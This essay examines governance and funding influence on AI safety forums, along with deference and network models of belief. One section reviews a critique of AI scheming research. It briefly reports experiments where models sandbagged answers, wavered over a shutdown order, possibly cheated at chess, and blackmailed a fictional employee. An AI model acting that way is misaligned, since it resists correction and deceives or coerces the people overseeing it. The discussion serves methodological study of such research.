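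These are reasonable arguments against giving a panel the final decision, but they don't address the main reason for having one, which is that Habryka had been arguing with Achmiz for years and so was judging his own dispute. One outsider could have read a random sample of Achmiz's comments and published an opinion, without the power to overrule Habryka. This would have taken a tiny fraction of the hours the moderators had already spent.

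### How the EA Forum compares

When the EA Forum's moderation team banned a critic, it openly acknowledged the worry that removing critics could create an echo chamber. This statement doesn't protect anyone by itself, but members can hold the moderators to it the next time a critic faces moderation. Habryka similarly conceded that Achmiz had helped to shield LessWrong from empty politeness.

A team is less likely than one person to ban someone over a private quarrel, since a colleague can object. But its members may share blind spots, and no single person is accountable for a bad decision, which was part of Habryka's complaint about committees. The team also depends on the Centre for Effective Altruism, which has cut its staff. With little time for each case, moderators may find it easier to remove a difficult critic than to argue for months.

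The two sites also have different norms about manners. Habryka wrote that LessWrong is neither LinkedIn nor the EA Forum, "and that is good and important". If the EA Forum is gentler, people who are sensitive to criticism may be more willing to post there, but weak arguments may go unchallenged for longer. Nobody seems to have measured either effect.

### LessWrong and the three-factor model

Kharazian and colleagues developed their model of governance capture for Wikipedia editions, so applying it to LessWrong is an extrapolation that they have neither tested nor endorsed.

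The first factor is how valuable the forum is as a target. LessWrong is a valuable one, since alignment researchers read it and it influences which ideas the field takes seriously. The second is how open the group of administrators is. LessWrong's is closed, because Lightcone hires the staff. The third is how far formal rules limit what administrators may do. LessWrong publishes its principles and its reasons for major decisions, but hardly any of this binds the head moderator. The combination of a valuable target, a closed group of administrators and few formal limits on their authority puts LessWrong in the model's highest-risk category, along with Croatian Wikipedia.

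This placement probably overstates the danger from outsiders. To control LessWrong's rules, a group would have to get its people hired, persuade Habryka, or have him replaced, each of which is harder than rigging an election with sockpuppets. The greater risk is that the people in charge or their successors come to favour an ideology, and members couldn't vote them out. Plenty of well-run forums with a single owner would also fall in this cell, and nobody knows how many of them go wrong.

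The ban also does not show that anyone has captured LessWrong. The forum clearly meets the control test, because Habryka and his staff decide who may post, but nobody has identified an ideology that the ban served. Davis finds it hard to believe that Achmiz's conduct was the real problem, because Achmiz's first official warning followed a comment disparaging the Center for Applied Rationality, which Salamon had co-founded. But Salamon wanted Achmiz to stay, and Davis, who is at least as harsh about the moderators as Achmiz, can still post.

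The reasons for the ban are more worrying than the ban itself. Habryka wrote that moderators need authority to "police the vibe" of comments, even when they can't fully explain how the wording creates that vibe. He also said that people who build useful things for the community can get away with bad behaviour for longer. A fair moderator may well need this much discretion, but an unfair one could use it the way some Croatian administrators used objections to language and style. An outsider would struggle to tell which kind of moderator they were dealing with.

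### How much the informal checks are worth

Published reasons are LessWrong's most useful check on its moderators. Habryka's announcement ran to thousands of words and linked to the disputed threads, so Davis could find where its summaries didn't match them. Croatian Wikipedia's critics had to document their complaints without such help from the administrators. Published reasons make errors visible, but Habryka doesn't have to correct them, and he set aside at most ten hours to answer comments.

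Open dissent has survived, with one notable exception. Davis's attack is posted on LessWrong itself and had more upvotes than downvotes, even though most commenters disagreed with it. But soon after the ban, a user called Sting asked in a post which top authors Achmiz had driven away. The post had 48 karma from 19 votes when Habryka removed it from the site's lists, leaving it available only to people with the link, and moved the question to a comment under his own announcement. He said he wanted to avoid repeating the argument across many threads, which might take him another 100 hours.

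He also said that moving threads was fairly routine. Davis found 80 unlisted posts in the site's data and saw no other case in which moderators had unlisted an established user's personal post over the author's objections. Limiting repeated arguments is a reasonable aim on a site where earlier ones had run to 60,000 words. But this question concerned the evidence for Habryka's own decision, so someone else should have handled it. Requiring another moderator to decide such cases would add almost no work.

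The check Habryka relies on most is users' ability to leave. He wrote that he feels comfortable governing with few checks because people can stop using LessWrong, which probably isn't a big deal for them. That is true for a casual reader, but less true for a researcher whose readers are all on the site. Davis points out that when Habryka planned the relaunch in 2017, he endorsed Salamon's case for a single shared place for discussion. The better LessWrong fills that role, the more a critic loses by leaving, and the less the possibility of leaving limits its moderators.

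The board could be a stronger check, because it can act without anyone having to leave. That depends on whether its members can really dismiss Habryka and keep him from coming back. Habryka has said he wants them to have that power, so Lightcone could settle the matter by changing its bylaws. Users would also need to know how to bring a case to the two directors he appointed, and at least one of them would have to be willing to rule against him.

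## Employers, funders and deference to leading figures

People can influence opinion on a forum without changing its rules. Employers and funders affect who has time to write. Some criticism can strain a writer's friendships or hurt their chances of being hired. Readers also adopt the views of a few prominent people and repeat them as their own. All of this could happen on LessWrong even if its moderators were fair, and moderation logs wouldn't record it.

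### Who pays for AI safety work

Most non-profits that work on AI safety depend on donors, and one foundation gives far more than the rest. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from a platform that also makes grants itself, gives these estimates:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M |
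| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | $40M |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100M |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M |
| Three smaller funders | about $1M | $25M |

By these figures, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) supplied about 72 percent of the money in 2025 and will supply about 54 percent in 2026. Coefficient and Longview together supplied about 83 percent in 2025. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient, describes both as affiliated with effective altruism.

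The shares are rough. Some money appears twice because funders give through one another, and Coefficient's 2026 figure covers catastrophic risks in general. The table also leaves out government funding and AI companies' spending on their own safety teams.

The funders are less independent of one another than they appear in the table. Coefficient's money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2026 Moskovitz also provided $29 million of the $63 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round and planned to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons.

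Habryka announced Lightcone Commons in July 2026. Its fifteen evaluators, who advise donors on about $45 million of grants, include Habryka, Yudkowsky and Scott Alexander, who are among the most influential people on LessWrong. No one has shown that a forum dispute affected any of the evaluators' recommendations, and no evaluator decides alone. But a researcher who wants to criticise Habryka's moderation may also be hoping for one of these grants.

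### How grants affect who writes

Grants give people time to write. If funders pay ten people who favour one research programme and one person who favours its rival, and each writes a post a month, readers will see 120 posts a year for the first programme and 12 for the second, whatever the forum's unpaid members think.

To show that this happens for ideological reasons, someone would need to know whom the funders turned down and why. That is difficult with Coefficient because, according to Manifund, it usually finds grantees through its own research rather than through applications. Many people it passes over never submitted a proposal that someone could examine.

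Habryka made the best-known accusation while the foundation was still called Open Philanthropy. He argued on LessWrong that hardly anyone he credited with shaping the field could still get the foundation's money for the work they thought most important. In his view, the foundation preferred grantees who would not say anything strange or controversial, and people learned this without being told. He called part of his account speculative. He was also an interested party, since the foundation had stopped funding Lightcone. Another user suggested a more ordinary explanation, that the foundation had only two people making technical AI safety grants and didn't fund much technical work from anyone.

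Later events fit Habryka's account poorly in at least one case. He had guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that Redwood Research could no longer get the foundation's support, but Coefficient has since given Redwood more than $70 million over two years. Moskovitz also contributed to Lightcone Commons, so harsh public criticism of his foundation did not permanently cut Habryka off from Moskovitz's money. But the foundation may have changed its policy, perhaps partly because of such criticism.

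Grant rounds with many applicants offer a better test. Researchers could compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one, since the two groups should be about equally good, and count what each group wrote over the next two years. This would measure how much a grant increases someone's presence on the forums. To test for ideological selection, evaluators could score pairs of proposals that differ only in their conclusions, such as whether an AI company's safety plan will work.

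### Jobs, friends and the cost of criticism

In a comment under his post *Do not conquer what you cannot defend* (2026), Habryka estimated that more than half of the people in AI safety, weighted by talent, work at frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models. He thought the community's general sense of how hard alignment is and how safely the labs are proceeding largely follows the labs' incentives. This is his impression, and he did not publish a count.

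The labs' share of the field's talent depends heavily on how researchers are weighted. Suppose the field has 1,000 people, 300 of them at the labs, and someone judges each lab researcher to be worth three of the others. The labs then have 900 of 1,600 talent points, or 56 percent, with 30 percent of the people. Someone who rated outside researchers more highly would get a much lower figure from the same list.

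Employers can limit what their staff write. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's review process was an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who mostly commented on how a paper would look. He said it affected which projects people were willing to start. Another former researcher there said the bar was much lower for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. These are anonymous accounts from one company, but they describe a direct way for an employer to keep an argument off a forum.

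Restrictions can also continue after someone leaves. An EA Forum post alleges that Anthropic's severance agreements contained concealed non-disparagement clauses, and that the company backed off only after people criticised OpenAI for a similar practice.

The influence of friendship is harder to document. Transformer reports that it would be hard to find a Bay Area safety researcher without close friends, colleagues or partners in the same office or at a frontier lab. One LessWrong commenter thought money mattered less than the awkwardness of telling people close to you that they should shut down a project they have worked hard on. Most people would probably soften that criticism or leave it to someone else without being asked.

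On 3 October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew its recommendation to fund the researcher John Wentworth, saying it had learned of public statements that it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". A donor may have good reasons to refuse to fund someone over what they say. The case doesn't show that the fund punishes criticism of itself or of AI companies, and its largest donor over the years, Jaan Tallinn, wants speed limits and off-switches for AI. But other applicants now know that the fund may consider their public statements, and they may avoid some subjects as a result.

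A forum could measure this kind of silence by asking the same questions in a signed survey and an anonymous one. If lab staff gave very different answers in the two surveys and everyone else's answers barely changed, that would suggest that lab jobs discourage people from speaking. Researchers could also compare what people wrote before, during and after a job at a lab, though a single case can't settle much. Jacob Coxon, for example, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over safety concerns and spoke at a protest outside its headquarters in November. He may have kept quiet about those concerns while he worked there, or he may have developed them late and left soon after.

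### Financial stakes in Anthropic

Anthropic has closer ties to the forums' users than other frontier labs do. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that seven former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021 and that most of its early staff came from the AI safety community. Many were also effective altruists. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that the company raised $81.3 billion in its November 2026 IPO and another $26 billion in a private sale.

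Anthropic's founders have said they will give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). If one percent of that went to AI safety each year, it would exceed Coefficient's expected spending on catastrophic risks in 2026. The company also matches employees' gifts of shares and, according to Rao's *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund* (2026), has promised at least 5 percent of its stock to such a fund. Nobody yet knows how much of this money will go to AI safety, and many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

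Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic and sat in on board meetings without a vote. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces a New York Times report that he has worried publicly about Anthropic and AI generally advancing too fast for society to control. In 2025 he and Tuna moved their stake to a non-profit so that they would not profit personally, but they haven't said which one. Tallinn, whose fund has been one of LessWrong's main donors, was also an early investor. One LessWrong member wrote that they had declined an invitation to join the first investment round, when the company was worth $1 billion, and recalled that Anthropic had invited several other rationalists and effective altruists.

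There is no public list of forum users who own Anthropic shares, so nobody can say what fraction of posts about the company come from people who would gain from its success. People who own no shares can also have an interest in how the company does. An EA Forum user pointed out that a movement expecting large donations from Anthropic's staff might go easy on the company, or be especially hard on OpenAI.

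Another EA Forum post, written in early 2026, turned this worry into two predictions. If it is justified, money from Anthropic shares should make up over 40 percent of funding for AI safety non-profits within five years, and organisations that call for binding limits on AI companies should grow more slowly than the rest. The author would admit being wrong if over half the money came from outside the industry and funded organisations produced findings that led to binding limits on Anthropic. The second prediction is more useful because Anthropic's money could dominate the field without affecting what anyone says. Slower growth among organisations that call for limits would suggest selection, provided their work was as good as that of the others.

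### How deference creates a false consensus

Benson-Tilsen (2025) writes in *The problem of graceful deference* that if someone had asked him in 2016 why he worked on decision theory, the study of rational choice, he would have argued at length that it would help with designing safe AI. He now wishes he had said, "Mainly because Yudkowsky has been working on that", and added that it seemed interesting and he knew mathematics. The long argument was also true, but it made his choice look more independent than it was.

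He believes many people made the same choice for the same reason, so the field put too much effort into technical research and too little into persuading the world not to build dangerous AI. He considers Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on the subject but thinks deferring to him did harm, because when everyone follows one person, they all make that person's mistakes.

The effect on the evidence is easy to calculate. Suppose ten people each answer a yes-or-no question, each has a 70 percent chance of being right, and a reader starts out with no opinion. If they reach their answers independently and all say yes, the odds that yes is correct are

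(0.7 / 0.3)^10 ≈ 4,800 to 1

If nine of the ten are repeating the tenth, the odds are only 0.7 to 0.3, or a little over 2 to 1. A reader who sees ten confident posts can't tell which odds apply.

Benson-Tilsen thinks something similar has happened with the belief that AI with human-level general abilities will arrive in less than a decade. He asks people to say when they are deferring, but not to stop, since nobody can investigate everything. Critics could then answer the two or three people whose arguments everyone relies on, instead of what he calls an "amorphous unaccountable ooze".

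Wei Dai, a long-standing LessWrong member, objected that people who planned to spend their careers on AI risk could have studied the main questions themselves. He said some of Yudkowsky's strategic errors had seemed obvious to him at the time, and he partly blamed Yudkowsky's confident style for the deference. He also asked whether it mattered that Yudkowsky had founded the organisation that paid Benson-Tilsen. Benson-Tilsen replied that being paid had made him feel more obliged to think for himself.

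The exchange ended with Benson-Tilsen banning Dai from commenting on his posts. Benson-Tilsen had repeatedly said that he was against over-deference, and felt that Dai was arguing with a position he didn't hold. He later withdrew his harshest description of Dai's reading. At least in this thread, readers rewarded Dai, who had attacked the judgment of LessWrong's founder. Dai's first comment had 31 karma, though he pointed out that an early strong upvote had put it on a list of popular comments, where more people would see it.

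Deference would be easiest to see when a leading figure changes position without offering a new argument. If members' forecasts moved the same way over the next month, the members would probably be following the person. If their forecasts moved only when the figure published new reasons, that would suggest they were weighing the reasons, though some might still be trusting the figure's reputation.

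### Are the forums too friendly to the labs?

Critics accuse forum members of trusting the labs, above all Anthropic, because their friends work there and their funders invested in it. They also accuse members of being so committed to the idea of an AI catastrophe that they accept weak evidence for it. Both accusations could be true of the same person, though they seem to conflict. Someone may believe that AI could kill everyone and conclude that careful people had better build it first. Anthropic warned investors in its own prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

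There is plenty of evidence against the first accusation, much of it on the forums. The EA Forum post that describes the severance agreements also accuses Anthropic's leaders of giving investors the impression that the company would not push AI capabilities forward, then doing so with Claude 3 Opus in March 2024. It says Moskovitz and a former FTX executive both got that impression. It also argues that the trust meant to keep the company to its mission may be too weak to restrain its leaders, and that the company lobbied to weaken safety laws. A commenter called the post very thorough and largely agreed with it. On the main charge, about capabilities, some Anthropic employees had told a LessWrong member that holding back was only a general aim at the time, never an explicit commitment.

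A second long post argues that Anthropic's founders have sped up dangerous AI development since their time at OpenAI. Its author admits that it isn't balanced and leaves out some of the company's good work. A forum controlled by the labs would be unlikely to leave such posts up.

Critics can be visible without having much effect, though. One regular EA Forum reader, commenting on the post with the predictions, said that such posts appear about once a month, usually get 20 to 50 upvotes, and almost never get a reply from anyone powerful in the movement. This is one reader's impression, and busy people ignore most posts. But it suggests that how often people with money and authority answer critical posts, or change something afterwards, is a better measure of critics' effect than the number of posts.

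By late 2026 parts of the safety community had openly broken with Anthropic. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". Anthropic replied that it remained true to its aim of showing that a careful company can also succeed commercially. The split is hard to reconcile with the idea that shares and friendships had silenced everyone, but it is weaker evidence about people who still work at the labs or hope to.

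### Are they locked into belief in catastrophe?

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, presents the most careful version of the second accusation. It compares studies of AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

Early results from teaching apes sign language were exciting. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Other researchers reported similar feats, mostly as anecdotes. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded his sessions with a chimpanzee called Nim and counted what Nim signed. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs, and that Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs asking for an orange, with no grammar. Funding for the field collapsed after these findings.

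Summerfield and colleagues see four of the same weaknesses in scheming research: reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, unclear theory, and language that exaggerates the results. In one experiment, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did. They treated this as a warning about models hiding their abilities, but it could equally show that models follow instructions. In another, researchers counted unexpected chess moves as possible attempts to cheat, but some may have been bad moves.

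The paper also argues that a frightening story can make an ordinary result look sinister. When a model is given contradictory instructions and wavers between completing a task and obeying an order to shut down, it seems to be fighting for survival. Nobody would worry if similarly contradictory instructions made it waver between recommending two desserts.

Summerfield and colleagues worry about groupthink because these studies came from overlapping groups of researchers in a community that already expected very powerful AI soon. They didn't measure whether this had biased the results. They write that they want better methods because they take the risks seriously, and they praise the field for sharing its code and data.

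One researcher who had worked on four of the criticised papers replied on LessWrong. He welcomed the paper and agreed that anyone estimating how often a model misbehaves needs good controls. But he argued that a single example can show that a model is capable of something, or disprove a claim that it always behaves well. He rejected the complaint about words such as "wants" and "pretends", arguing that if a model is playing a character with goals, those words describe the character, which is what users mostly deal with. He also denied that his colleagues had buried the fact that their blackmail experiment, in which a model threatened to reveal a fictional employee's affair, was artificial. He suggested that the early ape research may have been better than its critics allow.

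Part of his reply is convincing. One failure is enough to refute the claim that a lock never fails. But one failure in an unusual test is weak evidence of how often the lock fails on ordinary doors, and readers easily confuse the two. A quotation posted by Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, shows how this can happen. A member of Anthropic's alignment team told a journalist that the point of the blackmail exercise was to have results for policymakers that were "visceral enough to land with people". Choosing a vivid example doesn't make the result false, but its vividness is no guide to how common the behaviour is.

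The paper assessed research on models from 2025 and earlier, so it can't establish how newer models behave. The friendly reply counts against the idea that forum members can't tolerate criticism of their central belief. A firmer test would check whether scheming studies published after July 2025 use control conditions more often than earlier ones. Researchers could also show forum members the same experiment with either a menacing or a harmless story and ask how strong the evidence is. If members rated the menacing version as much stronger, the worry raised in the paper would be justified.

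### People who took jobs that matched their views

Many of these patterns have a simpler explanation, which is that people held their views before they took their jobs. People who think AI is dangerous, and that a careful lab can help, apply to careful labs. Funders with the same view give grants to people who share it.

Suppose 100 researchers are evenly split over whether it is good to work at a frontier lab. Forty of the fifty who approve take lab jobs, and so do five of the fifty who disapprove. Now 40 of the 45 lab employees approve (89 percent), compared with 10 of the 55 people outside (18 percent). It looks as if the labs changed their employees' minds, even though nobody's opinion changed.

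Joe Carlsmith's career fits this explanation fairly well. He joined Open Philanthropy full-time in 2019 and later led a team that investigated the beliefs behind its priorities, including how much was at stake with very powerful AI. He then moved to Anthropic and explained his reasons in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). His interest in AI risk clearly came before his job at Anthropic. But he showed the post to the communications staff of both organisations before publishing it, although he wrote that he spoke only for himself. He had also formed many of his views while working for Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, so his case doesn't rule out that the funder influenced them.

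Selecting people by belief can still harm a forum's reasoning. If people with one view get salaries and people with the other don't, the first group will have more time to write, and the forum will drift towards their view even though everyone is sincere. This would become capture only if some group used jobs or money to control the forum. No one has documented that on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum or the EA Forum, and Coefficient has little direct leverage over LessWrong now that it no longer funds the site.

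Following the same people over time would separate the explanations. If lab employees' views don't change after they join, selection explains the difference. If their views move towards their employer's, and the views of similar people who turned down offers don't, the job probably influences them. Even then, lab employees may have learned something that outsiders don't know.

### Disclosure and more varied funding

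Disclosing conflicts of interest is the easiest remedy, and some authors already do it. Holden Karnofsky, who once led Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. He wrote on the EA Forum that he had expected readers to assume she owned a lot of Anthropic stock, but he edited a post to say so and to mention her OpenAI shares. He declined to give amounts. He also objected to people inferring from his marriage that he agreed with Anthropic on a particular issue. His objection is fair, because a disclosed interest is a reason to check an argument more carefully but doesn't refute it.

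Carlsmith disclosed that he planned to accept Anthropic shares for the time being and might give them up later. He said he would try to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave the company or see its shares lose value. A commenter thought this wasn't enough for someone who works on Claude's character, since Carlsmith could lose a great deal of money by concluding that a model was unsafe. Another pointed out that a warning from a shareholder would be more believable because it would go against the shareholder's interests. However, this helps readers only if the shareholder gives a warning, because they learn nothing from silence.

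A forum could ask anyone who posts about an AI company to state their employer, any shares they own in AI companies and their recent funders. Honest authors would only need to add a sentence or two, but pseudonymous users might reveal who they are, and junior lab staff might decide not to post at all. Moderators also couldn't check most of the answers. Friendships would be even harder to cover, because the community is so small that almost everyone would have to list dozens.

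More varied funding would reduce the pressure itself. The research non-profit FAR.AI secured over $30 million in commitments in 2025 from several sources, including Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). An organisation like this can survive losing one funder. But having many funders protects critics only if the people behind them don't share the same interests. An industry body supports another of FAR.AI's backers, the AI Safety Fund, and Moskovitz's money now reaches two of its other backers.

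The same caution applies to the fall in Coefficient's share from 72 to 54 percent. Much of the fall comes from the expected arrival as a funder of the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI. Without that foundation, Coefficient's share in 2026 would be about 62 percent. An organisation that replaced Coefficient's money with the OpenAI Foundation's would make the field's funding more varied, but would itself depend more on an AI company's success.

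Two funders have adopted rules to address this. The Astralis Foundation takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient announced in October 2026 that it and Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, would by default keep no stake in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in, and would donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. It wants its AI policy grants to be independent of any financial interest in companies that the policy would affect. Coefficient's rule removes a motive to protect those companies, but the same people still choose the grantees. Astralis's rule keeps out lab money, but it also turns away many of the field's richest potential donors just as they are about to start giving.

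## Whether disagreement and separate venues protect accuracy

More varied funding would help a forum mainly by letting people with different views keep writing there. Many people expect this mix of views to make a forum more accurate, since opponents look for errors that people who agree overlook. Some evidence supports this, but it comes from Wikipedia, laboratory experiments and mathematical models rather than from AI safety forums.

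### Politically mixed teams on Wikipedia

*The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2017; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2019) studied the editors of about 230,000 English Wikipedia articles on politics, social issues and science.

The researchers estimated each editor's politics from how much text the editor had added to articles about American conservatism and American liberalism. Someone who wrote a lot about conservatism and nothing about liberalism scored close to +1, and someone who did the reverse scored close to −1. Editors who had written little about either scored near 0. A team's polarization was the variance of its members' scores. A team of four editors at 0 has a variance of 0, while a team with two at +1 and two at −1 has a variance of 1, although both teams average 0.

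An algorithm rated the articles on Wikipedia's six-step quality scale, which runs from "stub" to "featured article". Its ratings matched human ratings exactly about 63 percent of the time and were within one step 91 percent of the time.

More polarized teams had better-rated articles, even after the researchers allowed for article length, the number of edits and editors, and the editors' experience. One unit of polarization multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 19 for political articles and about 2 for the other two subjects. However, one unit is the entire possible range, and the variance among all editors of political articles was only 0.04. If the same relationship holds for small changes, adding 0.04 to a team's polarization would raise the odds by about 12 percent for political articles and 3 percent for the others.

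Disagreement may have helped by changing how editors argued. On the discussion pages, polarized teams argued at greater length but about fewer topics, were less abusive, and cited Wikipedia's policies more often. Balance between the sides seems to have mattered, because editors who tried alone to correct an article that a like-minded group maintained described more bitter conflicts, which often ended in bans.

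The study can't show that mixing editors with opposing politics caused the better articles. Editors chose what to work on, and those willing to work with opponents may be better editors. The measure of editors' politics is also rough. Among 28 American editors who stated a party preference, its correlation with their answers was only 0.35. A liberal who spent years correcting articles about conservatism would count as a conservative. The algorithm scored articles on features of their text, so a well-organised article could score highly and still be wrong.

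Kharazian and colleagues cite the study to explain why Serbian Wikipedia's politically mixed editors may have been an advantage. The study is harder to apply to LessWrong, where opponents don't have to agree on a single article and can ban each other from commenting on their posts. Wikipedia's editors also share rules that either side can invoke. In UChicago News' *Politically polarized teams produce better work, analysis of Wikipedia finds*, James Evans, one of the study's researchers, credits these rules for the site's success and warns that communities without them can become toxic.

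### Why sharing less can make a group more reliable

A group can also lose its variety of views because its members learn from one another too quickly. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) models scientists choosing between an old treatment with a known success rate and a new one that may be slightly better or slightly worse.

Each scientist has a degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that the new treatment is better. Those above 0.5 test it. The others use the old treatment, which teaches them nothing about the new one. Everyone then updates on their own results and those of the colleagues they are linked to, using Bayes' rule:

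odds after = odds before × P(result | new is better) / P(result | new is worse)

They apply this once for every result they see.

In Zollman's example, there are four researchers, and the new treatment is in fact better. C and D test it, and both have bad luck. Each result had a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment was better and 0.6 if it was worse, so each multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by 2/3.

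| Researcher | Belief at the start | If everyone sees both results | If each sees only their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

*Calculated from Zollman's figures.*

If they share their results, all four end up below 0.5 and nobody tests the new treatment again, so the group never discovers its mistake. The chance of two such results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent. If D doesn't hear about C's result, D stays above 0.5 and runs another test, which may correct the error.

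Zollman then simulated groups of scientists connected in different ways, thousands of times. In a ring, where each scientist hears from only two neighbours, the group found the better treatment more often than in a complete network, where everyone hears from everyone. In a well-connected group, a run of bad luck reaches everyone at once, and about four times as many scientists changed treatment after disappointing results as in a sparse group. However, the complete network was much faster than the ring.

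*The Impact of Connectivity on the Production and Diffusion of Knowledge* (2022) describes another drawback of close contact. In its economic model, people who can easily see the results of other people's experiments have less reason to run their own.

Some experimental evidence supports this too. *Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman, 2025) reviews several studies in which groups searched for good solutions to a problem. Groups sometimes did better when members could see less of one another's work, because they tried more varied approaches.

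### When the effect disappears

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) showed that the benefit of talking less depends heavily on the model's settings. In Zollman's model, the two treatments were very hard to tell apart because the old one worked 50 percent of the time and the new one 50.1 percent. With six scientists each running 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage shrank to about 2 percentage points when the new treatment worked 51 percent of the time, and disappeared at 53 percent.

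Larger groups also had less to gain from the ring. With 100 scientists and Zollman's original success rates, scientists in the ring reached the truth in every run, and those in the complete network did so in 99.12 percent of runs. But the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the complete network.

Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that restricting communication is bad general advice. Gathering more data makes a group more reliable with less delay, and scientists can also agree to keep testing an option that currently looks worse. The value of temporary disagreement on hard problems did hold up across the models.

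Many questions about AI alignment are hard in this sense. For example, researchers have little data on whether a training method that works on today's models will work on much more capable ones. If a forum's members settled such a question early, they could abandon a good research programme after a few discouraging results. To prevent this, they would need a few people to keep working on the unpopular programme and someone to fund them, but they wouldn't have to stop reading one another.

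### True results that mislead

In these models, everyone wants the truth. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) adds a propagandist, based on the tobacco industry's campaign to cast doubt on the link between smoking and cancer. In each round, the propagandist passes on only the scientists' real, unaltered results that happen to favour the worse option. These go to policy makers, who read research but don't do any.

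Suppose ten studies test a safety method that really works. Each study has a 60 percent chance of favouring the method if it works and a 40 percent chance if it doesn't. Six favour it and four don't. A reader who starts undecided and sees all ten should end up 69 percent confident that the method works. A reader who sees only three favourable studies and two unfavourable ones should be 60 percent confident. If someone then sends this second reader the other two unfavourable studies, the reader's confidence falls to 40 percent, even though every study was honest and the reader reasoned correctly from what was available.

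In many of the simulations, the scientists reached the truth while the policy makers became almost certain of the opposite. Policy makers did better when they consulted more scientists directly and when the studies were large, since large studies rarely give misleading results. Adding scientists often made policy makers' beliefs less accurate if they still consulted the same number, because the propagandist had more misleading results to choose from.

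Most forum readers are in the same position as the policy makers. A group could mislead them by upvoting and linking only the genuine results that suit it, and moderators would have no false claims to remove. A regularly updated list of all the studies on a question, including the failed ones, would be a better defence than a ban.

Giving each side equal space isn't a reliable remedy either. Weatherall and colleagues also simulated a journalist who always reported one result supporting each option, which slowed readers' acceptance of the truth. A forum that promoted one post from each side of every dispute could slow its readers in the same way. The model also complicates Zollman's case for slow agreement, because a long debate can help scientists avoid a mistake while giving a propagandist more time to influence everyone else.

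Holman and Bruner, in *The Problem of Intransigently Biased Agents* (2015), put the biased participant among the researchers. In their model, a drug company keeps sending six doctors inflated results for an inferior drug, while the doctors also share their own results. More communication helped in this model because honest results reached more people. When most doctors heard only from the company, two neighbours and one central doctor, the doctors used the better drug 42 percent of the time. When they all heard from one another, the figure rose to 63 percent.

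Letting doctors decide whom to trust helped even more. They gave less weight to sources whose results looked statistically unlikely given their own beliefs. In one setting where doctors with fixed connections almost never used the better drug, those who could adjust their trust used it 80 percent of the time. Large lies were easier to detect than small ones. But some doctors kept listening to the company because it had already shaped their beliefs, so its figures seemed normal.

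A participant who would say the same thing whatever the evidence adds to the variety of opinions on a forum but contributes little to its accuracy. Counting the different views on a forum is therefore a poor test of its health.

### Epistemic bubbles and echo chambers

Trusting people whose results fit one's own beliefs can also cut off honest critics. *Scientific Polarization* (2017) extends Zollman's model so that scientists come to distrust evidence from colleagues with different beliefs, as happened in a dispute over Lyme disease. A LessWrong post, *Comment on "Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization"*, explains a similar model in which people investigate three unrelated questions. They all learn the right answers if everyone accepts everyone else's results, but some never do if they doubt results from people who disagree with them on the other questions.

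The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes epistemic bubbles from echo chambers, which people often confuse. Members of an epistemic bubble don't hear outside voices, perhaps by accident, while members of an echo chamber have learned to distrust them. Showing people what they have missed may burst a bubble, but it is much less likely to work in an echo chamber, where members expect outsiders to be dishonest or foolish and may take a hostile article as confirmation of this.

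The alignment forums show some signs of a bubble. Some academics never post on LessWrong, and some safety researchers have ignored earlier work in neighbouring fields. Closer engagement with that work would help if lack of contact is the main problem.

The evidence for an echo chamber is weaker. Members often distrust outside institutions, and in the discussion under *Do not conquer what you cannot defend* several describe Wikipedia as politically biased. But they name specific articles and policies, which others can check, and others in the discussion defend Wikipedia. The detailed reply to the critics of scheming research also suggests that members can engage with outsiders. Some academics distrust LessWrong in turn, dismissing its users as overconfident amateurs.

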